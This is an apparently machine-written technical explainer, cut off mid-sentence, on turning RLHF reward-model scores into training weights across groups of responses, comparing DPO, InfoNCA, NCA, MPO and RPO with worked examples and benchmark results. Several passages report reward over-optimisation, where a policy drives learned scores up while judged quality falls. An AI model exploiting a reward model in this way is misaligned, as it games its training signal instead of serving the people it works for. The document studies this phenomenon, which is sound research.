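# Reward-model scores as a training signal over several responses: normalisation and over-optimisation

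## From preference labels to scores for several responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements of quality instead of text to imitate. Annotators, who may be people or other AI models, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model assigns a single number, the score, to any response to any prompt, and this score replaces the annotators' judgements in the rest of the training. The language model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. Developers keep a frozen copy from before this stage, the reference policy, to measure how far the policy has moved.

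A common method is to sample a group of K responses to one prompt, score each one, and train the model to make some more likely and others less likely. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, note that scoring a group takes K evaluations, while comparing every pair takes K(K−1)/2, so a group of four needs four scores or six comparisons. They also object to the usual shortcut of pairing the best response with a random one of the rest, because it discards the other responses and all the score values. But using those values requires knowing what they mean, and the training of a reward model only partly determines that.

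### The Bradley–Terry loss

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and two responses, it sets the probability that an annotator prefers the first to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r$ is the score. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training minimises the negative log-probability of the labels in the dataset,

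$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over pairs in which $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost. Each step pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down with equal force, and the force equals the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer: 0.5 when the two scores are level, about 0.05 once the gap has reached 3. It shrinks but never reaches zero.

The network is usually a language model with one extra linear layer that turns its last hidden state (the vector of numbers it computes for the whole text) into the score. Statisticians developed much of the theory for ranking chess players, where each player has their own strength parameter and plays many games. In reward modelling, a single network has to score every response to every prompt, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) warns that the classical results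 therefore do not carry over directly.

### The free constant

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding the same number to both scores doesn't change it. Scores of 4 and 2 fit a label exactly as well as scores of 104 and 102. The number can also differ from prompt to prompt, so for any reward model $r$, every function of the form $r(x,y) + C(x)$ has the same loss on every dataset of this kind. The labels therefore don't determine how scores compare across prompts, such as the score of a poem and the score of an answer about tax.

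This causes problems when comparing scores that do not share a constant. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of combining several reward models, notes that the minimum or median of their scores is meaningless if each model has its own $C(x)$. It adds a small penalty on the square of the sum of each pair's two scores, which pulls the pair towards balance around zero. A common form of regularisation in paired-comparison statistics, which adds fractional wins and losses to every matchup, shrinks the differences between scores but does not fix their location. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) therefore still requires a separate centring constraint.

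The pairwise loss does not determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores, but in a trained network that constant still seems to carry information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled four human-rated responses to each of 378 prompts and used six reward models to select the best 30% of the whole pool. They then subtracted from every score the mean score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. This does not change the ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three models trained on pairs and 0.07 to 0.15 for the three trained on ratings of single responses, which do determine the constant. Networks trained on pairs apparently learn something about which prompts have good responses, although the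 pairwise loss does not require it. Subtracting the constant loses useful information only when scores are compared across prompts.

### Why the scale varies as well

Doubling every score, by contrast, changes the predicted probabilities (a 73% preference becomes 88%), so enough labels from annotators who behaved as the formula assumes would determine the scale. But a score gap measures how reliably annotators agree, and only indirectly how much better one response is. If one pool of annotators picks the better of two summaries 73% of the time and a more careful pool picks it 95% of the time, the fitted gaps are 1.0 and 2.9 for the same two summaries.

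*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses a model in which each compared pair has its own multiplier, so that some pairs can be noisier than others. It proves that any set of distinct values that puts every compared pair in the majority's order can then reproduce the observed choice probabilities exactly, so the probabilities determine only the order within those pairs. Real reward models assume one noise level for all pairs, which gives their scores a definite scale, but that scale comes as much from the assumption as from the data.

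Most datasets also give each pair a single hard label, which records the preferred response but not how strong the preference was. If the network can fit such a label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, from 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and has no minimum at any finite gap. In the framework of *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a hard label is equivalent to an infinite target gap, while a label softened to 90% confidence has a target of 2.2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, met this problem when they used a large reward model to label pairs and always marked the higher-scoring response as the winner, however small the margin. They had to rescale the resulting models' scores afterwards against soft labels. They also shifted each model's scores so that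 the starting policy averaged zero, which makes models comparable on average but does not remove the constants specific to individual prompts.

How far the score gaps grow then depends on when training stops. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated the contributions of the final linear layer and the hidden states to the score. They found that the layer's weight vector kept a length of about one throughout training, while the distance between the hidden states of winning and losing responses rose steadily and varied more and more between pairs. They saw this in 3-billion-parameter models from two families. A longer run therefore tends to give more widely spread scores, whether or not the model has learned anything more about quality.

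A point of score has no fixed meaning across reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading open reward models to score every entry in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In a 2-billion-parameter model, the scores ranged from about 4.6 for "LOVE" to below −9.6. The ten models differed substantially despite having similar training objectives.

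### What the scores are meant to achieve

The standard goal is a policy with high scores that stays close to the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, taken over responses sampled from the policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on. Far from that text, the score can keep rising while quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

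This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a widely used training method, DPO:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. The parameter $\beta$ acts as a temperature. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$.

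The two ambiguities now come apart. A constant $C(x)$ multiplies every term for a prompt by the same factor, which $Z(x)$ divides out again, so it has no effect on the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove this alongside the matching fact about preferences. Scale has a large effect: multiplying all scores by ten is the same as dividing $\beta$ by ten. A developer who swaps one reward model for another with wider scores, and keeps $\beta$, has loosened the leash without touching it. Taking logarithms of the solution also gives the relation that losses over stored responses exploit,

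$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x).$$

The left-hand side can be computed for any policy and is called that policy's implicit reward. For the optimal policy, it equals the reward model's score up to a constant that depends only on the prompt.

The overall scale of the scores probably matters little when reinforcement learning uses Adam, the usual optimiser, and no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues expected their rescaling to make no difference to reinforcement learning because Adam is insensitive to the overall size of the loss, and they ran almost all of that training without the penalty. Their argument covers only a factor common to every prompt, so it does not apply when scores are spread more widely for some prompts than for others.

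### Best-of-n

A developer can also use scores without training the policy. Best-of-n draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding a constant to all of them or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change the choice. This makes best-of-n a convenient baseline for comparing the other methods.

The procedure implicitly defines a new policy, and the conventional figure for its distance from the reference policy is

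$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This formula can be derived by ranking all possible responses by score and defining $u$ as the share of the reference policy's probability that lies at or below a given response. For a single draw, $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws, it has density $n u^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, which equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This gives 0.64 nats at $n = 4$ and 5.9 at $n = 1000$. Because the divergence grows only logarithmically with the number of draws, Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 samples to reach about 10 nats.

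The derivation treats $u$ as continuous, which is not strictly true. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound and gives a case where it is far too high. If there are two equally likely responses and one is better, best-of-n can at most put all the probability on the better one. The divergence therefore cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The paper bounds the formula's error by $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely response. At $n = 1000$, this guarantees accuracy only if every response has a probability well below one in two million. That condition normally holds for replies of a paragraph or more, but not for one-word answers.

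### From scores to response weights

Training the policy means changing its parameters $\theta$, and nearly every method does so with an update of one form:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x).$$

The gradient of a response's log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely. The number $w_k$ is the response weight. The update moves the policy towards the response if the weight is positive and away from it if the weight is negative, and a larger magnitude gives a stronger push. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) calls this number the "gradient coefficient" and uses it to organise supervised fine-tuning, DPO and several reinforcement-learning algorithms. Sun and colleagues derive the same sum for groups of K responses, but with the opposite sign because they minimise a loss.

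Methods differ in where the responses come from and in how they turn scores into weights. Fine-tuning on the best-of-n response gives that response a weight of 1 and the others 0. DPO gives the preferred response of a pair a positive weight and the other an equal negative one, and both shrink towards zero as the policy's implicit rewards come to agree with the label. DPO ignores the size of the score gap. Chen and colleagues' loss uses the score gaps by turning the group's scores into target probabilities with a softmax. In reinforcement learning, the weight is an advantage, which is a score measured relative to a baseline and sometimes rescaled.

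Two small groups of responses show why the choice matters. Group A has the scores 4, 2, 1 and 1. Group B has 2.04, 2.02, 2.01 and 2.01, the same pattern with gaps a hundred times smaller. Best-of-n picks the first response in both groups.

Using the raw scores as weights would push up the probabilities of all eight responses. Subtracting 5 from every score would not change the Bradley–Terry loss, but the same rule would then push all eight probabilities down. The difference averages out over very many samples, but with four responses per prompt its effect is large and arbitrary. A good rule should therefore at least give the same weights when a constant is added to every score.

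It is less clear how the rule should handle the width. If the two groups come from different reward models, B's scores may be narrow only because its model's training stopped early or used noisier labels. In that case, the two groups should get the same weights. If one reward model scored both, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the top response in A an 88% chance of beating the runner-up and the top response in B a 50.5% chance. Equal weights would then train the policy as strongly on a near-even preference as on a fairly confident one. Weights proportional to the gaps would give B almost no influence. That is right if B's four responses are near-paraphrases, but it wastes training signal if they differ in a way that annotators would care about and that barely affects the scores. The four scores alone are not enough to tell which is the case.

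## Losses over stored responses with scores

Sampling new responses during training is slow, so many developers train on a fixed file of prompts, responses and scores. DPO needs pairs, and the usual shortcut keeps the best of four responses and a random other. Leaving aside the common factor $\beta$, DPO then starts with a weight of 0.5 on the winner, −0.5 on the loser, and 0 on the two dropped responses. These weights are the same for group A (scores 4, 2, 1 and 1) and group B (2.04, 2.02, 2.01 and 2.01), and they are the same whether the loser in group A scored 2 or 1.

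### InfoNCA

The loss that Chen and colleagues propose for whole groups, InfoNCA, comes from a guessing problem. Draw one response from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and K−1 from the reference policy, shuffle them, and work out the probability that response $k$ is the one from $\pi^*$. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to $\pi^*(y_k\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x)$, because all the other factors are the same whichever response is the odd one out. The formula for the optimal policy gives this ratio as $e^{r_k/\alpha}/Z(x)$, where $r_k$ is the score and $\alpha$ now stands for the KL coefficient. $Z(x)$ is the same for every response and cancels, which leaves

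$$p_k = \frac{e^{r_k/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j/\alpha}}.$$

This is a softmax of the scores with temperature $\alpha$. The policy in training implies its own answer to the same problem, a softmax of its implicit rewards:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{\hat r_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{\hat r_j}}, \qquad \hat r_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x)}.$$

InfoNCA is the cross-entropy between the two, $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$. Its derivative with respect to $\hat r_k$ is $q_k - p_k$, so the response weight is

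$$w_k = \beta\,(p_k - q_k).$$

At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are zero and $q_k$ is 1/4 for each of the four responses. With $\alpha = 1$, the targets for group A are 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. Subtracting 0.25 gives starting weights of about 0.56, −0.14, −0.21 and −0.21, again leaving $\beta$ aside. The starting weights for group B are 0.005, 0.000, −0.0025 and −0.0025, about a hundredth as large, so B has very little effect on InfoNCA training compared with A. The weights always sum to zero, and adding a constant to all four scores doesn't change them.

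DPO is the special case with $K = 2$ and $\alpha$ approaching zero. The target then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and the loss becomes DPO's, $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$. DPO's weights never quite reach zero, but in the general loss a response's weight reaches zero when $q_k = p_k$ and changes sign if the policy overshoots. This equality holds across the group when the gaps between implicit rewards equal the score gaps divided by $\alpha$.

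The match constrains only the responses in the file. If the file contains four of the millions of replies the policy could give, the loss fixes the relative probabilities of those four but does not directly control the probabilities of the rest.

### What the temperature does

At high temperatures the softmax is nearly linear, and the starting weights are approximately

$$p_k - \frac{1}{K} \approx \frac{r_k - \bar r}{K\alpha},$$

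where $\bar r$ is the group's mean score. This is plain centring with a constant scale. At $\alpha = 10$, group A's weights are about 0.05, 0.00, −0.03 and −0.03. At low temperatures the softmax picks a winner, and the weights approach 0.75 for the top response and −0.25 for each of the others, however far behind they are. The second response in group A shows the change between these regimes. Its score of 2 is exactly the group mean, so centring would leave it alone, but at $\alpha = 1$ it already gets a weight of −0.14 because the exponential gives so much of the target to the top response.

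For two responses scored by a Bradley–Terry reward model, setting $\alpha = 1$ makes the target $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, the model's prediction of how often annotators would choose the first. Ratings from 0 to 10 don't define such a probability, so the developer has to tune the temperature. A single temperature also can't correct for differences between prompts in the spread of scores. Group B at $\alpha = 0.01$ gets exactly the weights that group A gets at $\alpha = 1$, but group A's target at $\alpha = 0.01$ is a hard label.

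The implicit reward contains $\beta$, so matching it to $r_k/\alpha$ gives an optimal policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/(\alpha\beta)}$, and the product $\alpha\beta$ acts as the KL coefficient. Chen and colleagues used 0.01 for both coefficients by default, with scores from 0 to 10. A half-point gap between two responses then gives target odds of $e^{50}$ to one, and the optimal policy would multiply the reference policy's odds between them by $e^{5000}$. They measured a KL divergence of 0.47 after one epoch, so training stopped far from that optimum. The learning rate and the length of the run must have kept the policy close to its starting point, because such a small coefficient could hardly have done so.

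### Falling likelihood and NCA

DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. The loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between their implicit rewards. Implicit rewards of 1 and −1 give the same loss as −1 and −3, but in the second case both responses are less likely than under the reference policy. The lost probability goes to unscored responses outside the dataset. DPO's weight on the preferred response is always positive, so its probability presumably falls because updates that make other responses less likely also change parameters it depends on.

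Chen and colleagues therefore propose a second loss, NCA, based on a guess about one response at a time: did it come from the optimal policy or from the reference policy? If both are equally likely beforehand, the probability of the first is $\sigma(\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}))$. This depends on the ratio itself, so the constant that InfoNCA leaves free now matters. With $Z(x)$ estimated from the group's own scores, the loss is

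$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[p_k \log\sigma(\hat r_k) + \tfrac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-\hat r_k)\Big].$$

The first term raises each implicit reward and the second lowers it. At the start, the weights are half of InfoNCA's, so both losses initially push the policy in the same direction. Each NCA weight reaches zero when $\hat r_k = \log(K p_k)$, which for group A at $\alpha = 1$ gives implicit rewards of 1.18, −0.82, −1.82 and −1.82. The gaps between these values match the gaps between the scores, but NCA also fixes their level, which InfoNCA does not. The best response's target share is never below $1/K$, so its implicit reward at the optimum is never below zero.

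DPO and NCA respond very differently when both responses in a pair have become less likely than under the reference model. At implicit rewards of −1 for the preferred response and −3 for the other, DPO gives them weights of 0.12 and −0.12, while NCA with a hard label gives them 0.60 and −0.02, which pushes the preferred response's likelihood back up. In Chen and colleagues' training curves, the likelihood of preferred responses rose under NCA and fell under DPO and InfoNCA.

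DPO and NCA differed most on reasoning tasks, where both were trained only on pairs. These tasks are scored by checking answers against known solutions or running code, not by a reward model. Averaged over eight benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 24.5 before this training, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. A larger mixture-of-experts model fell from 56.3 to 50.1 with DPO and rose to 57.9 with NCA. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fall in the preferred response's likelihood does more damage on reasoning tasks because that response is often the correct solution, while in open-ended chat many other replies would do as well. The result is evidence for fixing the level of the implicit rewards, but the experiments did not test whether score sizes help.

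### The UltraFeedback tests

UltraFeedback is a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from various language models. GPT-4 rated each response from 0 to 10. Chen and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on this dataset with several losses. They evaluated the results on MT-bench and AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge, and also asked people to compare answers to MT-bench prompts with the DPO model's answers.

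| Training loss | Responses used per prompt | MT-bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate | Human preference over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 6.45 | 85.2% | – |
| DPO, best against one random other | 2 | 7.34 | 90.6% | 50% |
| DPO, best against each of the other three | 4 | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 4 | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 4 | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
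| NCA | 4 | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

Training with any of these losses improves the starting model far more than switching from one loss to another. InfoNCA leads DPO by 0.29 points on MT-bench, which has 80 questions, and by 1.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval, which has 805. For a win rate near 91%, the sampling error on 805 questions is about one percentage point. NCA scores slightly below DPO on AlpacaEval. Human raters prefer NCA and InfoNCA to standard DPO, but they prefer DPO trained on three pairs to standard DPO just as much. If the raters judged each MT-bench question once, the sampling error would be five or six percentage points.

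The comparison with three-pair DPO also helps show how much the loss itself contributed. At a temperature of 0.01, InfoNCA's targets are practically hard labels, so its starting weights are 0.75 for the best response and −0.25 for each of the other three. DPO's weights, summed over the three pairs, are 1.5 and −0.5, exactly double InfoNCA's, and Adam largely removes the effect of a common factor. The two losses differ only in how the weights fade later in training. A gap of 0.41 points on MT-bench between two such similar methods suggests that noise accounts for a good part of the differences in the table.

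In a separate test, Chen and colleagues kept the best response for each prompt and varied the number of others. The average of four results (both losses on both benchmarks, with MT-bench rescaled to 100) rose from 81.9 at $K = 2$ to 82.4 at $K = 3$ and 83.5 at $K = 4$. This increase is consistent with a benefit from the extra responses, although InfoNCA's AlpacaEval score fell from 90.7 to 90.2 before rising to 92.4.

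GPT-4 both supplied the ratings and judged the results, so the benchmarks mostly measure how well each loss trains a model to match GPT-4's preferences. Chen and colleagues chose these benchmarks to match the definition of the rewards. Training a model to follow GPT-4's consistent errors, such as overrating long answers, would count as success. The targets were almost hard labels, so the experiment tests the value of extra responses much more than the value of their exact scores. Chen and colleagues did try temperatures up to 3.33, and found that performance depended less on $\alpha$ than on $\beta$.

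### Contrasting two sets: Multi-Preference Optimization

A loss can also use the scores only to sort responses into good and bad. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, split each group at its mean score and train the policy to favour the upper set $Y^+$ as a whole. Their loss, MPO, is

$$-\log \frac{\sum_{k \in Y^+} e^{\hat r_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\hat r_j}}.$$

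With one response in each set, this loss is DPO. A response in the lower set has weight $-q_k$, and one in the upper set has weight $q_k/Q - q_k$, where $Q$ is the upper set's total share of the softmax. In group A, only the score of 4 is above the mean of 2, so that response starts with a weight of 0.75 and the other three start with −0.25 each. Group B splits the same way, so its weights are the same. With scores of 4, 3, 1 and 1, two responses would be above the mean, and the starting weights would be 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. Adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them by a positive constant therefore doesn't change the weights, but the scores' relative sizes still determine which responses fall in each set.

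Both formulas are proportional to $q_k$, so among the good responses, the one that the policy has already come to favour most is pushed up most. The loss can approach zero even if that response takes all the probability and the other good ones lose theirs. MPO's optimum is also more extreme than InfoNCA's, because it drives the relative probability of every lower-set response to zero. Gupta and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since InfoNCA leaves some probability on responses that annotators disliked. But InfoNCA's optimum is also the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, given the scores. MPO treats a response just below the mean like the worst in the group, which makes sense only if the score differences within each set are meaningless.

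The weighted version, W-MPO, is meant to bring back the sizes. It adds each score's absolute distance from the group mean, times a coefficient, to that response's logit (the number that goes into the softmax):

$$\hat r_k' = \hat r_k + c\,|r_k - \bar r|.$$

Gupta and colleagues say that this gives outliers more influence. In group A the distances are 2, 0, 1 and 1. With $c = 1$, the top response starts with a softmax share of 0.53 instead of 0.25, so its weight falls from 0.75 to about 0.47 (1 − 0.53). The formula weakens the push on the best outlier in the group because the bonus raises that response's share as if the model already preferred it, which leaves less to correct. The signed distance, which they use in their appendix in place of the absolute one, cuts the weight further, to 0.19.

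An unusually bad response does get the promised emphasis. With scores of 4, 4, 4 and 0, the last response's starting weight goes from −0.25 to −0.71, because the bonus treats it as wrongly favoured. Within each set, the bonus also shifts weight towards the responses farthest from the mean. Overall, W-MPO trains harder on groups with one terrible response and less hard on groups with one excellent response. Multiplying a group's loss by the spread of its scores would emphasise informative groups more directly. Subtracting the bonus from the upper set's logits would turn it into a margin that the policy must exceed.

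Gupta and colleagues tested the losses on UltraFeedback with two base models, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for answer length, MPO won 18.4% of comparisons with both models. DPO won 16.6% with Mistral and 16.9% with Llama-3, DPO on all pairs won 14.9% and 16.3%, and InfoNCA won 14.8% and 15.9%. InfoNCA did worse than DPO, the reverse of Chen and colleagues' result on the same dataset. A variant of MPO with only the top response in the upper set won 15.2% and 17.3%. This variant is InfoNCA's low-temperature limit, so accepting several good responses may have helped. On Arena-Hard, MPO and DPO were within half a point of each other for both models.

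They also sampled five responses per prompt from instruction-tuned models, scored them with a learned reward model, and used the top two and bottom two. MPO then reached 49.0% with Llama-3 8B, against 40.3% for DPO. But they took the DPO figure from an earlier paper, so the responses and the reward model, rather than the loss, may explain part of this gap.

Adding the deviation weights raised the length-corrected win rate from 49.0% to 52.1% with the Llama model and from 28.2% to 29.5% with the Mistral model. Each result has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so neither difference is conclusive. The printed code makes the weighting an even less likely cause. It divides the scores by a constant before taking the deviation and then multiplies by $\beta$. With the constant set to 10 and $\beta$ to 0.01, as stated, the coefficient $c$ is 0.001, and the top response's weight in group A changes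 by less than 0.001. The paper also reports that shrinking the deviations tenfold or more lowered the Mistral base model's win rate from 20.3% to 14.4%. Shrinking them towards zero should bring back unweighted MPO, which scored 18.4%. Differences of several points between runs therefore seem to come from something other than the weights.

### Fitting gaps to gaps: Reward-aware Preference Optimization

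NVIDIA developed Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) for its Nemotron-4 340B model. Its idea is to make the gap between two implicit rewards equal to the gap between the two scores, times a scale $\eta$. The original version compares the gaps after turning both into probabilities. If $\Delta r$ is the score gap and $\Delta\hat r$ the implicit-reward gap, the loss is the KL divergence from a coin with probability $\sigma(\eta\,\Delta r)$ to one with probability $\sigma(\Delta\hat r)$. The first response's weight is

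$$\sigma(\eta\,\Delta r) - \sigma(\Delta\hat r).$$

With $\eta = 1$, the top two responses start with weights of ±0.38 in group A and ±0.005 in group B. DPO would use ±0.5 in both groups.

Sun and colleagues extend this to K responses by replacing the two coins with two softmax distributions. The loss becomes

$$\sum_{k} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k} = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k + \sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p$ is the softmax of $\eta r$ and $q$ the softmax of the implicit rewards. The last sum contains no policy parameters, so the gradient is that of the cross-entropy alone. With $\eta = 1/\alpha$, this is InfoNCA's gradient exactly. One method has two names and two derivations, one from a guessing problem and one from fitting gaps, and a result for either applies to both at the same settings.

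RPO can also use a squared distance between centred implicit rewards and centred scores. The weight then grows in proportion to the mismatch, without limit. A softmax weight stays between −1 and 1 before multiplication by $\beta$. On fresh samples, the squared form is equivalent to leave-one-out REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method.

The ablations by Sun and colleagues are better controlled than the UltraFeedback comparisons. They sampled responses to 120,000 prompts from a fine-tuned Llama-3 model and scored them with a 340-billion-parameter reward model. They then used that same reward model as the judge, measuring how often it preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter policy, with 95% confidence intervals over three runs:

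| Loss on stored responses | K | Win rate on held-out prompts | Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 70.5 ± 1.2% | 71.6 ± 2.0% |
| RPO with KL | 2 | 69.1 ± 1.5% | 72.8 ± 0.8% |
| RPO with KL | 4 | 70.2 ± 1.5% | 72.3 ± 0.3% |
| RPO with squared distance | 2 | 63.3 ± 1.3% | 62.8 ± 0.2% |
| RPO with squared distance | 4 | 60.1 ± 0.3% | 63.8 ± 1.1% |

Four responses did no better than two, and the softmax loss did no better than DPO. The 70-billion-parameter policy showed the same pattern on held-out prompts in single runs, where DPO reached 81.7%, RPO with two responses 78.7%, and RPO with four responses 77.1%. The squared distance was clearly worse at 8 billion parameters, perhaps because the groups with the widest gaps dominate it.

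This result counts against the idea that score sizes are valuable in themselves. The judge used in the test had also supplied the scores, so every score was exactly right by the test's standard, and conditions were close to ideal for a loss that uses score sizes. However, Sun and colleagues tuned $\eta$ between 1 and 100, which corresponds to temperatures between 1 and 0.01, so the best runs may have used nearly hard labels. With 120,000 prompts, pairs may also have already contained as much information as the model could learn in one epoch.

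Other tests did find a benefit from larger groups. Chen and colleagues used UltraFeedback's own responses, which came from different language models and so probably vary more in quality than samples from one model. This variation can't be the whole explanation, because Gupta and colleagues report steady gains from two to eight responses per prompt with MPO even when the Llama-3 8B model being trained had written all of them. They used a different loss and a different reward model from Sun and colleagues, and chance could account for some of the disagreement. In Sun and colleagues' tests, fresh responses made a bigger difference than any change to the softmax loss. With four responses per prompt, sampling from the policy during training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 70.2% to 78.6%. That gain required the judge's own scores, since with a reward model learned from the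 preference pairs the win rate was only 57.3%, and the learned scores kept rising while the judge's fell.

### Score size or rank

Some losses use the scores only to rank all the responses. RRHF, an early example from 2023, adds a ranking penalty to ordinary fine-tuning so that higher-ranked responses get higher probabilities. Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), from the same year, contrasts the best response with all the others, then the second with those below it, and so on. In Gupta and colleagues' tables, RRHF scores well below DPO with both base models, at 11.6% and 12.1% on AlpacaEval 2, although these figures too come from an earlier paper.

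The starting weights show how each kind of loss uses the same four scores. The weights all leave out $\beta$, and the pairwise and ranking losses skip comparisons between tied responses.

| Loss | Group A (4, 2, 1, 1) | Group B (2.04, 2.02, 2.01, 2.01) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 1.50, 0.50, −1.00, −1.00 | same as A |
| PRO's ranking term | 0.75, 0.42, −0.58, −0.58 | same as A |
| MPO | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | same as A |
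| InfoNCA or RPO with KL, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.56, −0.14, −0.21, −0.21 | 0.005, 0.000, −0.0025, −0.0025 |

The full-order losses make the second response more likely because it scores higher than two others, while MPO and InfoNCA make it less likely. The full-order losses are right if a score of 2 already marks a good answer. If only the first response is acceptable, part of their update makes a poor response more likely. The scores can't be used to tell which is the case if their constant is unknown.

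Losses that use the sizes of the scores protect against many small errors among near-ties, while losses that use only the split or the order limit the damage from one large error. Suppose the reward model overrates the third response in group B by 0.05, so that it now scores 2.06 and comes first. MPO gives it a weight of 0.25, the same as the true best response, and the full-order losses push it up hardest. InfoNCA at $\alpha = 1$ gives it 0.007, so the mistake does little harm. Now suppose the third response in group A scores 5 instead of 1. InfoNCA gives it 0.45 and the true best response only 0.006. MPO again gives both of them 0.25, so the best response still gets half of the upward push. A moderate temperature is a compromise between using sizes and using only the split or the order, but it gives no way to tell whether a high score is wrong.

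Gupta and colleagues argue for sets because MPO doesn't need a well-calibrated reward model. In *REFA*, a related method without a reference policy, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) recommend weighting by score when stored responses have reliable, fine-grained scores. They prefer the unweighted loss for responses sampled from the policy and scored by a reward model, where noise is a greater concern. The unweighted loss suits a reward model that makes occasional large errors, but the group B example favours weighting by score when the model mostly misorders near-equal responses. The experiments with InfoNCA, MPO and RPO did not compare losses based on size with losses based on rank at several levels of noise, so they don't show how large the errors must be before rank becomes the safer choice.

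## Reinforcement learning with group-relative scores

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses for each update instead of using stored ones. For each prompt in a batch, the current policy generates K responses and the reward model scores them. The training program subtracts a baseline from each score to get the advantage, which serves as the response weight. It then averages the weighted gradients over the batch and moves the parameters a small step.

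This rule comes from differentiating the expected score. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The score-weighted gradient of a sampled response therefore points, on average, in the direction that raises the expected score fastest. Ronald Williams published this estimator, REINFORCE, in 1992. To add a KL penalty, developers often subtract $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the score before using it to weight the gradient.

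### What a baseline changes

Subtracting a number $b$ from the score changes the expected gradient by

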